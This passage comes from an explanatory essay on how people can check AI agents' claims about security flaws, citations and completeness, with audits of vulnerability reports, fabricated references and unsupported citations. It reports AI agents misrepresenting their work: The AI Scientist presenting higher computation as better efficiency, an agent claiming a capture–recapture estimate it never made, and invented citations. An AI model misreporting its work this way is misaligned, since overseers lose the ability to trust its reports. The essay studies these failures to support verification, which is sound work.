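If the agent's file crashes the parser every time, the company knows that the flaw exists. It doesn't yet know whether an outsider can trigger it, which is another claim in sentence (d). The service might accept messages only from the company's bank, or an earlier step might reject malformed ones. The best check is to send the message to a copy of the whole service through its public entrance. Somebody still has to judge whether the copy resembles the real service. Shakevsky and colleagues had to use language models to infer realistic setups from each project's documentation, because the projects had no precise statement of whom they trust.

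A behaviour can look dangerous without being a vulnerability. Software for building AI agents often has to run commands or open files on request. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 such projects. Only one met the study's criteria for a vulnerability, and one more was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 did not qualify because of protections or limits on how people use the software. For example, a program might pass outside text to the command line, but only if the command is on an approved list. Cui did not pick the 22 at random, so they don't give a general rate.

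Severity depends even more on judgement. A crash in the payment parser is a nuisance if the parser restarts within a second, but an emergency if one message can stop all payments for an hour. Revelio also found 16 crashes in which a program tried to use an address that points nowhere. Hou and colleagues reported these as ordinary bugs because maintainers often don't consider them security problems. None of the 19 flaws they did report as security issues scored as low severity under CVSS, a standard scoring formula, but they judged that about half probably were.

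Experts can disagree about whether a finding matters for security. To compare Mjolnir with simpler agents and cut-down versions of itself, MacDonald and colleagues had maintainers label findings from each. When more than one maintainer labelled the same finding, they agreed only 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. One maintainer counted missing safeguards as flaws, while another cared more about whether an attacker could exploit the finding on its own. Some of the disagreement was about facts. The researchers examined all 26 disputed findings and judged 6 to be false alarms. In 5 of those, the dissenting maintainer had spotted a protection that the other had missed.

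An agent may also claim that a flaw is new. A search of the project's bug reports and the public vulnerability database can disprove this, but it can't prove that nobody else knows about the flaw. Antiproof found three flaws that other people had already discovered but not yet made public.

The company can reproduce the crash and test whether the flaw is reachable on a realistic copy of its system. It can search for earlier reports of the flaw but can't prove that none exist. It has to decide for itself how serious the flaw is.

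### Anthropic's count of 37,966 candidates

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses them to look for flaws in open-source software and publishes a running count on a disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
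| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The six outside firms try to reproduce each finding, so their results are much better evidence than the model's own opinion. But the 94.2% applies to only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic gave priority to those that looked critical or highly severe instead of choosing at random. The remaining 31,590 could contain a larger or smaller share of false alarms. Reviewing a random sample of 400 of them in the same way would give their share of valid findings to within about five percentage points.

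"Valid" is also a broad term that includes flaws somebody had already reported and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they don't consider that kind of attack a threat. Anthropic suggests that the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact, although it lags behind. Of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, 12% had a patch. The others may be awaiting a fix, or they may be unimportant or wrong. More than half of the 5,087 went to maintainers without the outside review, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives.

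Outsiders can't recompute any of these totals, because Anthropic keeps a finding's details secret until its disclosure window closes. This is sensible, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. In the meantime, it publishes a hash commitment, made with the standard function SHA-3-512, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The dashboard listed 7,349 of these commitments.

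If the details that Anthropic later reveals match a fingerprint on the list, Anthropic already had exactly those details when the fingerprint appeared. The fingerprints of findings that Anthropic has withdrawn stay on the list, marked as withdrawn, so readers can count them.

The fingerprint does not show that Anthropic was the first to find the flaw, or even that the flaw is real, since a false report has a fingerprint too. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and, according to the dashboard, can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the fingerprint or first listed it. Firm evidence of the date requires a copy of the list that someone other than Anthropic saved at the time. Showing that a flaw is real without revealing it requires a cryptographic proof.

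### How the reports to curl changed

From April 2019, curl paid people who reported vulnerabilities. *The pressure* and earlier posts on Stenberg's blog describe how this went wrong. The scheme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as large numbers of AI-written reports arrived. A maintainer might need hours to refute a frightening report that a language model could produce in seconds. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

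The reports soon got much better. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, made-up reports were no longer a problem and the confirmed share was back at 15–16%, although almost every report now involved AI. The number of reports had roughly doubled since 2025. Ending the payments may have helped, but Stenberg, quoted in etn.se's *New problem*, mainly credits better tools. Many projects that had made no such change saw the same improvement.

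Working demonstrations are part of this change. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from autumn 2026, Stenberg writes that AI tools now often supply good demonstrations, which used to be hard for reporters to produce. It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the demonstrations, because the models that write them also got better at finding flaws.

Better reports also made more work for curl's maintainers, who took a break from vulnerability reports for all of July. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) then announced an October release that would fix all 22. One was curl's first "high" severity flaw since 2023. An Anthropic researcher had found it and reported it with a complete container for reproducing it. The flaw could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine, but curl didn't rate it "critical" because a real attack would need several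 unlikely conditions to hold at once. Curl assigns one of four severity levels by judgement and doesn't use CVSS scores. Since 26 October it has handled low and medium severity flaws in public, where anyone can dispute the rating.

In November an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, along with inputs or programs to reproduce them. The maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. So 41 of the 45 (91%) described real problems, close to the 94.2% on the dashboard, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. The gap may be smaller for other projects, since the service itself had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and curl had recently tightened its criteria for that level. Stenberg adds that many AI-reported flaws depend on combinations of options that people are unlikely to use. Of the other four reports, three described behaviour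 that wasn't a bug. The fourth had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

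## Whether a cited source exists and says what is claimed

Sentence (c) of the payment report is "A published study found the same fault in another system." It doesn't name the study, so the agent first has to add a reference. An employee can then ask six questions, listed here from most to least mechanical.

| Question | What the agent can attach | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the source exist? | A permanent identifier or a web address | Look it up |
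| 2. Do the details match? | Authors, title, journal and year | Compare them with the registered record |
| 3. Do the quoted words occur in it? | The exact quotation, its page and a saved copy | Search the copy |
| 4. Does the passage support the claim? | The claim next to the passage | Read both |
| 5. Is the source reliable and uncorrected? | The result and date of a search for correction notices | Repeat the search, then assess the study's methods |
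| 6. Does it fairly represent the literature? | The agent's searches, and any studies that disagree | Read other work on the subject |

A program can settle the third question and most of the first two by string matching, which compares one piece of text with another. The fourth requires judgement about what the passage means. For the fifth, a program can look for a retraction, but no database records whether a study's methods were sound. The sixth requires knowledge of the field, and a claim that no earlier work exists is even harder to check.

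### What the agent can attach

A persistent identifier is a code that stays with a publication even if its web address changes. For research papers, it is usually a DOI, which is registered with the paper's title and list of authors. The agent should copy these details from the register, because a language model that writes them from memory may invent them. In one case, Microsoft Copilot was given correct identifiers from PubMed, a medical database, and asked to turn them into formatted references for a commentary in the journal PNAS. According to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), most of the resulting references did not appear in any public database, and PNAS retracted the commentary in July 2026, partly for that reason.

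For a web page, the agent can save a copy with the date and a fingerprint, but the fingerprint doesn't show that the website ever displayed that page. A copy in an independent archive is better evidence, and cryptographic methods can also prove what a website served. The agent should give the position of each quotation in the source so the employee can read the sentences around it.

Corrections and retractions are easy to look up through Crossmark, one of the services covered by Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, which links papers to these notices. But the absence of a notice is weak evidence that a paper's references are real. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a paper that cites a non-existent *Nature* article attributed to one of the site's founders.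 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led a large audit of biomedical papers, said in an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that 98.4% of those with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted.

A real source can also be worthless. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, a business that mass-produces dubious studies. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers, and those citations could pass the first three checks.

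### When every mechanical check passes

Suppose the agent expands sentence (c) to "A published study found that upgrading this date library raises failed payments by 60%." It attaches a DOI, a saved copy of the study and a quotation from page 6: "Failed payments were 60% higher at shops that had upgraded the library."

The employee finds that the DOI leads to an article with the right authors, title, journal and year. The copy matches its fingerprint, the quoted sentence appears word for word on page 6, and no correction notice exists.

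The claim is still wrong because the study did not show that the upgrade caused the failures. It found only a correlation, by comparing shops that had upgraded with shops that had not. The agent also left out the next sentence on page 6, which limits that correlation: "Among shops with only domestic customers, the two groups did not differ." Shops that sell abroad had upgraded sooner, and banks refuse more foreign payments.

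A program that compares words would not detect the problem, because the claim and the quotation use mostly the same words. The employee only has to read one sentence further to find it, which is easy with the page number and much slower with only a link to a 30-page paper.

### Invented references in published papers

Most measurements of invented references come from published papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers by searching for each title in large publication databases and then in Google Scholar. A title may be missing because it was invented or because the software misread the reference. They therefore treated the share of missing titles before chatbots became common as the normal error rate, and counted only the increase above it.

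By August 2025, the increase was 1.91% of references on SSRN, a preprint site for the social sciences, and 0.39% on arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and computing. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles, and 0.21% on the biology preprint site bioRxiv. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. About 79% of invented references got past arXiv's moderators, and 85% of the invented references in a sample of bioRxiv preprints were still there in the journal version.

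This method gives the rate of invented references but doesn't identify which ones are invented. It assumes that ordinary errors are as common as they were before, and it misses references that combine a real title with false authors.

Topaz's audit, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026, checked PubMed Central for individual fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 of them in 2,810 of about 2.5 million papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

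The two audits agree on the trend but differ widely on the rate. Topaz reports 57 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues report that 0.27% of references were fabricated in August 2025, which is roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers at about 51 references per paper. Much of the difference is probably because Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which an invented reference may lack.

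A faulty checker can greatly overstate how many citations are fabricated. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models were "phantoms". The November version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), corrected this to 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. The first program read references from PDF files, where spaces had disappeared and other text had run into the identifiers, so real DOIs looked invented. It also found no references in 16 of the papers. İlter traced 731 of the 939 supposed phantoms back to the papers' source files, and none was fabricated. The new audit records failed lookups separately, so a database that doesn't respond no longer counts against a reference.

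Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls *chimeric references*, which mix details of real publications with invented ones. One gave the correct arXiv number for a paper called Self-Refine but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Looking up the number would seem to confirm the reference, so the second check has to catch it. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and İlter had to read the entries to identify the others. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which found 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education, gives a similar example with a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors.

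Eleven of İlter's 13 missing titles were in two papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues found missing titles spread thinly across many. İlter's sample of 50 papers is too small to show which pattern is typical.

Other counts also show a rise in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. The rise may not have lasted. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 28 November carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". Neither large audit goes beyond early 2026.

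### Dead, changing and paywalled sources

Agents often cite web pages, which can disappear. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten AI systems from 2025 or earlier. They looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the address as deleted if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

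Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented and up to 7% led to deleted pages. *Deep-research agents*, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations, invented 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for chatbots that run a simple search. Some addresses counted as invented may have belonged to real pages that the archive never saved. These rates are not comparable with those for published papers, whose authors may have removed some invented references before submitting.

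Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing addresses as they wrote, dead links fell below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because of a paywall or a block on automated visits. The researchers tried 600 of these in browser software and found that 89% were either live or blocked but accessible. A failed automatic visit should therefore count as "undetermined".

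A paywall still prevents some readers from checking. Copyright may prevent the agent from sharing the whole paper, but it can attach a short quotation, the page number and a fingerprint of the file. A colleague with a subscription can then check the quotation. The fingerprint may not match even if the text is identical, because some publishers stamp each download with the date or the name of the library. For a confidential source, such as an interview, the agent can publish only a fingerprint, as Anthropic does for undisclosed flaws. Tiltack and colleagues point out that the fingerprint doesn't prove that the interview is authentic or that what the person said is true.

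### Unsupported citations in agents' reports

A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. For each claim and its citation, they tested whether the page opened, was on the right topic and supported the claim. Language models judged the last two.

Onweller and colleagues found that, for the 11 commercial models they tested, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. But the share of citations that supported the facts they were cited for ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. This share fell when models could search more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the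 models mix up facts when combining many passages.

The scoring is strict, so these figures may exaggerate the problem. A citation at the end of a passage counts as the source for every uncited sentence before it, each source has to support the claim by itself, and "uncertain" counts as a failure. The models are also no longer the newest. Even so, all 14 scored lower on whether their sources supported the claim than on whether the sources were on topic.

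A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three systems in which several agents pass notes to each other. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports came from the main agent, which assembles the report. About 31% of the main agent's errors were sentences that went beyond its notes. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out the reference for a sentence that matched the notes.

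Citations can also disappear during editing. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), one agent, Sonar, revised its reports after reflecting on its own drafts, and 68% of the revised reports had no citations. The citation check therefore has to cover the final text.

### How researchers score support

Scoring usually takes four steps:

1. Split the report into claims, often one per sentence.
2. Pair each claim with its citations.
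3. Fetch each source and find the relevant passage.
4. Decide whether the passage *entails* the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage should also accept the claim.

The first step, splitting sentences into claims, affects the score. If a source supports only half of a sentence, the sentence is partly supported, but splitting it gives one supported claim and one unsupported claim. For the last step, judging whether the source supports each claim, researchers use people, a general language model or an *entailment model*, which is trained to label whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

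Hirsch and colleagues repeat the entailment test on fewer and fewer passages from an agent's notes to find out what went wrong. They first test whether all the passages that bear on a sentence together entail it. If they don't, the agent added something. They then remove passages without a citation and test again. If the sentence fails at this step, the agent relied on uncited notes. Finally, they keep only the passages whose citations appear with the sentence. If it fails only then, the agent left out a citation.

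To measure how far scorers agree, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Hirsch and colleagues' method gave the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences. Chance alone would give about 37%, so κ is (0.76 − 0.37) ÷ 0.63, or 0.62. Two people who labelled the sentences independently had a κ of 0.71, so the method agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other.

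Other studies found less agreement. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared human assessors with GPT-4o, an older model, on 6,742 pairs of sentence and source. Both labeled each pair as full, partial or no support. They agreed on 56% of pairs, compared with about 34% expected by chance. GPT-4o was more lenient and chose "no support" about half as often as the assessors did. When assessors could see GPT-4o's label first, agreement rose to 72%, though the label may have influenced them.

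The human assessors were not always right either. In a study of the disagreements, another person re-examined 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (κ = 0.27) than with the first assessor (κ = 0.07).

Raters can give similar average scores and still disagree about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot for students, GPT-5.4 and human raters scored how well answers stuck to their sources. Their averages were 1.67 and 1.63 out of 2, but κ was only 0.40. Scoring with this level of agreement may be good enough for comparing two chatbots, but an employee can't rely on it to check a single citation.

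### A checker that accepted 291 of 302 unsupported answers

Tiltack and colleagues mention a study in which a checker in production use accepted 291 of 302 answers that people had labelled unsupported. The study, *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), exists and contains these numbers. But anyone who quotes them also needs to know what the checker was and what "unsupported" meant.

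Alpay and Alpay took 900 AI-written answers from RAGTruth, a public dataset in which people have marked every stretch of text that the supplied evidence doesn't support. An answer with even one such stretch counted as unsupported, which left 598 supported answers. They tested a checker from a system called Lightcap, running on a small language model, Ministral 14B. It judged several things together, including whether the answer met the request, covered each part of it and used its sources. For comparison, they asked the same model only whether the evidence supported every factual statement.

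| Method | Unsupported answers accepted | Supported answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production checker | 291 of 302 (96.4%) | 95.2% | 33.8% |
| Single question about support | 41 of 302 (13.6%) | 66.9% | 9.3% |
| Accept everything | 302 of 302 (100%) | 100% | 33.6% |

The production checker was no better than having no checker. The single question worked far better but rejected a third of the good answers. Since both methods used the same model, the difference must come from what the model was asked and how. The result shows that a company should test its checker on answers people have already labelled, including plenty of bad ones. It covers one product and small models, so it doesn't show how often other checkers fail.

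Alpay and Alpay also changed the recorded fingerprint of the evidence for 65 answers that the checker had already approved. The software still allowed all 65 to be published, because the approval was tied to the answer and the request but not to the version of the evidence. If the payment agent cites a web page that later changes, the old verdict should expire.

### Recording which passage supports which claim

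In February 2026, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues proposed in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that deep-research agents record the links between claims and evidence as they work. They argue that agents can now write a report in minutes, so the slow part is tracing each claim to its evidence. They call an agent auditable if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with much less effort than it took to produce them, using only the report, the record of links and the cited sources.

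A log of the agent's actions isn't enough for this, and neither are general standards for recording provenance. A log may show that the agent opened a paper, but not which passage supports which sentence. Rasheed and colleagues' record instead connects excerpts from sources to reasoning steps and then to claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a "supports" link also has a strength between 0 and 1. They propose four measures:

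- *Provenance coverage*: the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness*: the share of citations whose source entails the claim, judged by an entailment score above a chosen threshold.
- *Contradiction transparency*: the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions.
- *Audit effort*: the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

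The claim about the date library would count fully towards coverage, because it leads to an exact passage, but it should fail on soundness.

They argue in part that agents find sources by searching for similar text. A paper reporting that a treatment works and one reporting that it doesn't use many of the same words, so a search returns both without showing which supports the claim. This would help explain why Onweller and colleagues found so many citations that were on topic but unsupported. Rasheed and colleagues also describe an agent, The AI Scientist, that tried to reduce the computation needed for training. Its method improved accuracy but required more computation, and the agent still presented this as better efficiency in its paper. Evaluators spent hours reading code and logs to work out what happened.

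Rasheed and colleagues argue that better models will not make such records unnecessary, because readers need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is right. This seems correct. They also argue that the records are worth the effort, because checking by hand afterwards can take more effort than writing the report. That depends on how many claims anyone would check.

Better record-keeping won't remove two weaknesses in the proposal. Soundness depends on an entailment score, and scorers often disagree. The agent also writes the links between passages and claims itself, so each link is another claim to check, although the reader knows where to look.

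Contradiction transparency also covers only the sources the agent retrieved. If the agent never found four other studies showing that the library upgrade had no effect, its report could still get a perfect score.

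## Claims that nothing was missed

Sentence (e) of the payment report is "I found no other flaws." Taken literally, it describes only the agent's search, and it would be true even if the agent had stopped looking after the first flaw. The company will probably read it as the much stronger claim that there are no other flaws. Agents make similar claims about other work. An agent writing a literature review may state that no earlier study exists, and a research agent may report that it completed all planned runs.

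### Why absence is harder to prove

A single example can prove that something exists, so one message that crashes the parser proves the claim "An outsider can crash the parser". A claim of absence, such as "No message crashes the parser", stays open however many harmless messages are tested, but anyone who finds one message that causes a crash can easily refute it.

Complexity theory, which studies how much work problems take, sorts yes-or-no questions by which answers have a short certificate that a program can check quickly. A question is in the class *NP* if every "yes" has such a certificate, and in *coNP* if every "no" does. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP because the filled-in grid is the certificate. A sudoku with no solution has no obvious short certificate. A list of every way to fill the grid would show that none works, but for a large grid it would be astronomically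 long.

Most researchers believe that some "no" answers to NP questions have no short certificate, but nobody has proved it. A fast method for solving every NP problem would prove them wrong, because a checker could then solve the sudoku itself. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in November 2026 according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reports that OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving one standard NP problem takes exponential time. That makes some searches faster in principle, but it doesn't supply a short certificate for "no".

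All this assumes that a program can test each x exactly. Without a specification, it can't test exactly whether x is a flaw, so sentence (e) is even harder to certify than the claim that a sudoku has no solution.

### Absence claims that have proofs

The odd cycle in a graph, which proves that no two-colouring exists, is one exception. There are several others.

If a claim concerns a finite list, a program can check every item. It can check "None of these 412 files calls the old parser" in seconds, although somebody still has to confirm that the service has only 412 files.

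Many questions about hardware and software come down to whether a logical formula has a solution. Suppose two settings, a and b, must satisfy four rules:

1. a is on or b is on.
2. a is on or b is off.
3. a is off or b is on.
4. a is off or b is off.

A solver that finds no solution can output a proof, in a format called DRAT, as a series of new rules ending in a contradiction. Here the first new rule is "a is on", because if a were off, rule 1 would need b on and rule 2 would need b off. The second is the contradiction, because with a on, rule 3 needs b on and rule 4 needs b off. A small program can check each step without repeating the solver's search. DRAT also allows steps that delete a rule or add one that doesn't strictly follow, as long as the addition can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. The proofs can be long, and one from 2016 about Pythagorean triples took up about 200 terabytes.

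*Bounded model checking* applies the same method to programs. The checker builds a formula that has a solution exactly when some run of at most k steps reaches a forbidden state. A solution is a witness, and a proof that none exists shows the program is safe for k steps. If the company checks every sequence of up to 20 payment messages, a flaw that needs 21 could remain.

A *type system* is a set of rules that a compiler enforces on every program, and it can rule out a whole class of errors. The Rust compiler rejects ordinary code that might use memory it has already freed. Programmers can mark sections as "unsafe" to bypass some of these rules, so an agent that relies on this guarantee should list those sections. The compiler would still accept a service that lets customers approve their own refunds.

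In each of these cases, someone has stated exactly what counts as an error and where to look for it, but a claim of "no other flaws" includes neither detail.

### A proof that only one side holds

Sometimes a short certificate of absence exists but only one person has it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, use this to protect software against hostile agents. Their tool, RedHerring, adds decoys to a program. A decoy looks like a known type of security flaw, but the dangerous part can never run. To reach it, an input x would have to satisfy

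x² mod N = A,

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. RedHerring chooses N and A so that no x does.

A small example is N = 77 and A = 6. The defender knows that 77 = 7 × 11. If x² left a remainder of 6 when divided by 77, it would also leave 6 when divided by 7. But a square divided by 7 can only leave 0, 1, 2 or 4, so no such x exists. Someone who didn't know the factors could try every x from 0 to 76. RedHerring's N has about 617 digits, too many for that search, and the best method known is to find the two secret primes whose product is N. Anyone who has the primes can confirm with a short calculation that no solution exists.

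A quick test can also expose some impossible values of A without using the primes. RedHerring evades this test by choosing an A that is not the remainder of a square for either prime. For example, no square leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7 or by 11. The two failures cancel out in the test, so A gets the same result as a true square.

Nobody has proved that the problem is hard without the primes. In early December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's cyber agency confirmed that one such discovery is valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). It is therefore unclear whether the discoveries affect RedHerring's arithmetic.

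The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested found 39% to 60% fewer real flaws, depending on the model, when each program contained five decoys. Agents leave much unchecked even without decoys. In 300 runs by the model Qwen3.8-Flash, checking a hypothesis about a flaw took 11.1 times as long as forming one. This figure is probably an overestimate, because a language model sorted the steps and counted ambiguous ones as checking.

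The agent formed 9,551 hypotheses over those runs. It never started checking 2,250 of them and abandoned another 4,576 partway, so it settled fewer than three in ten. An average run ended with about 23 hypotheses unsettled, yet the agent could still have written "I found no other flaws". An agent's report should list the unsettled hypotheses, since the company may want to pursue some of them.

### Recomputing the search

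An employee can recompute the search for flaws or studies, but not their absence. Medical researchers have long dealt with this in *systematic reviews*, which try to find every study on a question by a method others can repeat. Under PRISMA, a widely used guideline for reporting such reviews, researchers should report most of the details below. The example is an invented record for the claim that no earlier study describes the parser's fault.

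| Part of the record | Example | What an employee can check |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | Two publication databases and a preprint site | Whether an obvious one is missing |
| Queries and dates | "payment parser" AND crash, 14 November 2026 | Whether the query returns the same papers |
| Results | 212, including 31 duplicates | Whether the counts match |
| Coverage | 181 titles screened, 24 papers read in full | Whether the log shows that the agent opened all 24 |
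| Reasons for exclusion | 19 concern other faults, 5 report no crash | Whether the reasons fit the papers |

The counts may differ slightly on a rerun, because databases add older papers later. Matching counts show that the agent ran the search it described, but the search may still have been a poor one. If a study calls the parser a "message decoder", every rerun of this query will miss it. An employee who sees the query may think of the missing term, but is much less likely to if they see only the sentence "no earlier study exists".

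For a security review, besides recording files and attacks, the agent can also report the share of the code that its tests ran. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) show in *PROBE* that such coverage figures are easy to overrate. They took 20 software projects as they stood in January 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents asked to audit a whole project found under 1% of these bugs. The researchers then divided each project into small groups of files and gave each group its own session, covering every source file outside the tests. The best of ten models still found only 20.8% of the bugs.

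A manual review of 100 entries in the reference list rejected 12 as errors. If 12% of the whole list were wrong and the agents had found none of the wrong entries, the best score would still be below 24%. The test did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

When a search stops finding new items, that is also weak evidence that few remain. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), the model Grok found 18 new bugs in the first third of its budget, 6 in the second and 1 in the last. Another model, Sol, found 116 bugs in the same programs, including 43 in the last third of its budget. It is also unclear whether software runs out of flaws. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security research, cites one study that found fewer flaws after years of audits and another that found no clear decline.

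### Planting known flaws

The company can estimate how much an agent misses by hiding known flaws in a copy of the service. Suppose it plants 20, and the agent finds 15 of them along with 12 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the agent finds about 75% of the real flaws. The estimated number of real flaws is then 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16, so the agent probably missed about 4. This estimate is rough because the company planted only 20 flaws. The agent's true success rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%, which would put the number of real flaws between about 13 and 24.

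The method also helps when the agent finds no real flaws. Suppose the company thought the service was equally likely to contain exactly one more flaw or none. An agent with a 75% success rate would miss an existing flaw a quarter of the time. If it finds none, the company should lower its estimate of the chance that a flaw remains from 50% to 0.125 ÷ (0.125 + 0.5), or 20%.

For a literature search, the planted items can be relevant papers that a specialist already knows about and doesn't mention to the agent. If the search misses three of ten, it probably misses others too.

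Planted items have to resemble real ones, and even their number can matter. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested older open-weight models on files with a known number of flaws. One model found 91% of the flaws when each C file had one, but 39% when each had nine. An agent should not choose its own test items. Paina and colleagues found that local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic, make up a larger share of what agents report than of what maintainers fix, while failures to handle some kind of input make up a smaller share. An agent that planted flaws of the kind it usually notices would get too high a score.

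### Estimating from two searches

*Capture–recapture* needs no planted items. Biologists developed it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose two searchers examine the payment service separately. The first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second searcher found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If that searcher found 60% of all flaws, then the 30 are 60% of the total:

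total ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50.

Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is (40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50, so about 4 remain. Chapman's version, which corrects a bias in small samples, is (41 × 31) ÷ 25 − 1, or 49.8. The usual 95% range extends to about 55.

An agent that reports a capture–recapture estimate should attach the two lists it compared, so that anyone can recount the overlap. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that said it had used capture–recapture but had only scaled up a small sample.

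The calculation assumes that a flaw found in one search is no more or less likely than any other to be found in the other search. This assumption fails when both searchers overlook the same places. Suppose the service has another 50 flaws in configuration files that neither searcher opens. The true total is 100, but the searchers still find 40 and 30, with 24 in common. The estimate is still 50, although they have missed 54 flaws instead of 4, and a reader can't detect the error from those three counts alone.

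Two runs of the same model are likely to share blind spots. When Paina and colleagues compared bugs of the same type, runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Capture–recapture on two such runs would mostly estimate how many bugs that model tends to find. Using different tools helps only if they miss different things. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of passwords and keys exposed by web applications, reports 27 that turned up only when people looked by hand.

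Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how badly this can go wrong. The task was to estimate how many actions a set of incomplete logs had missed, and a separate ledger held the true count. Two of the logs lost entries in the same outages. With those two alone, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state, which the outages did not affect, raised this to 269. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, and counting them all as failures would give 269 of 300.)

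Even three records were not always enough. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs 20% more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true count only 18.7% of the time, and it was barely wider than before. The only way to find such a problem is to examine how the records are made. An agent that reports a capture–recapture estimate should therefore explain why its two searches would miss different things.

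### The checker that reported 41/41

"All planned runs were completed" looks like the easiest of the three claims, because the plan is a finite list. One of the research agents that Lee and colleagues tested still got it wrong. The agent, Claude Fable 5, was extending a quantum algorithm, and the mistake took four steps:

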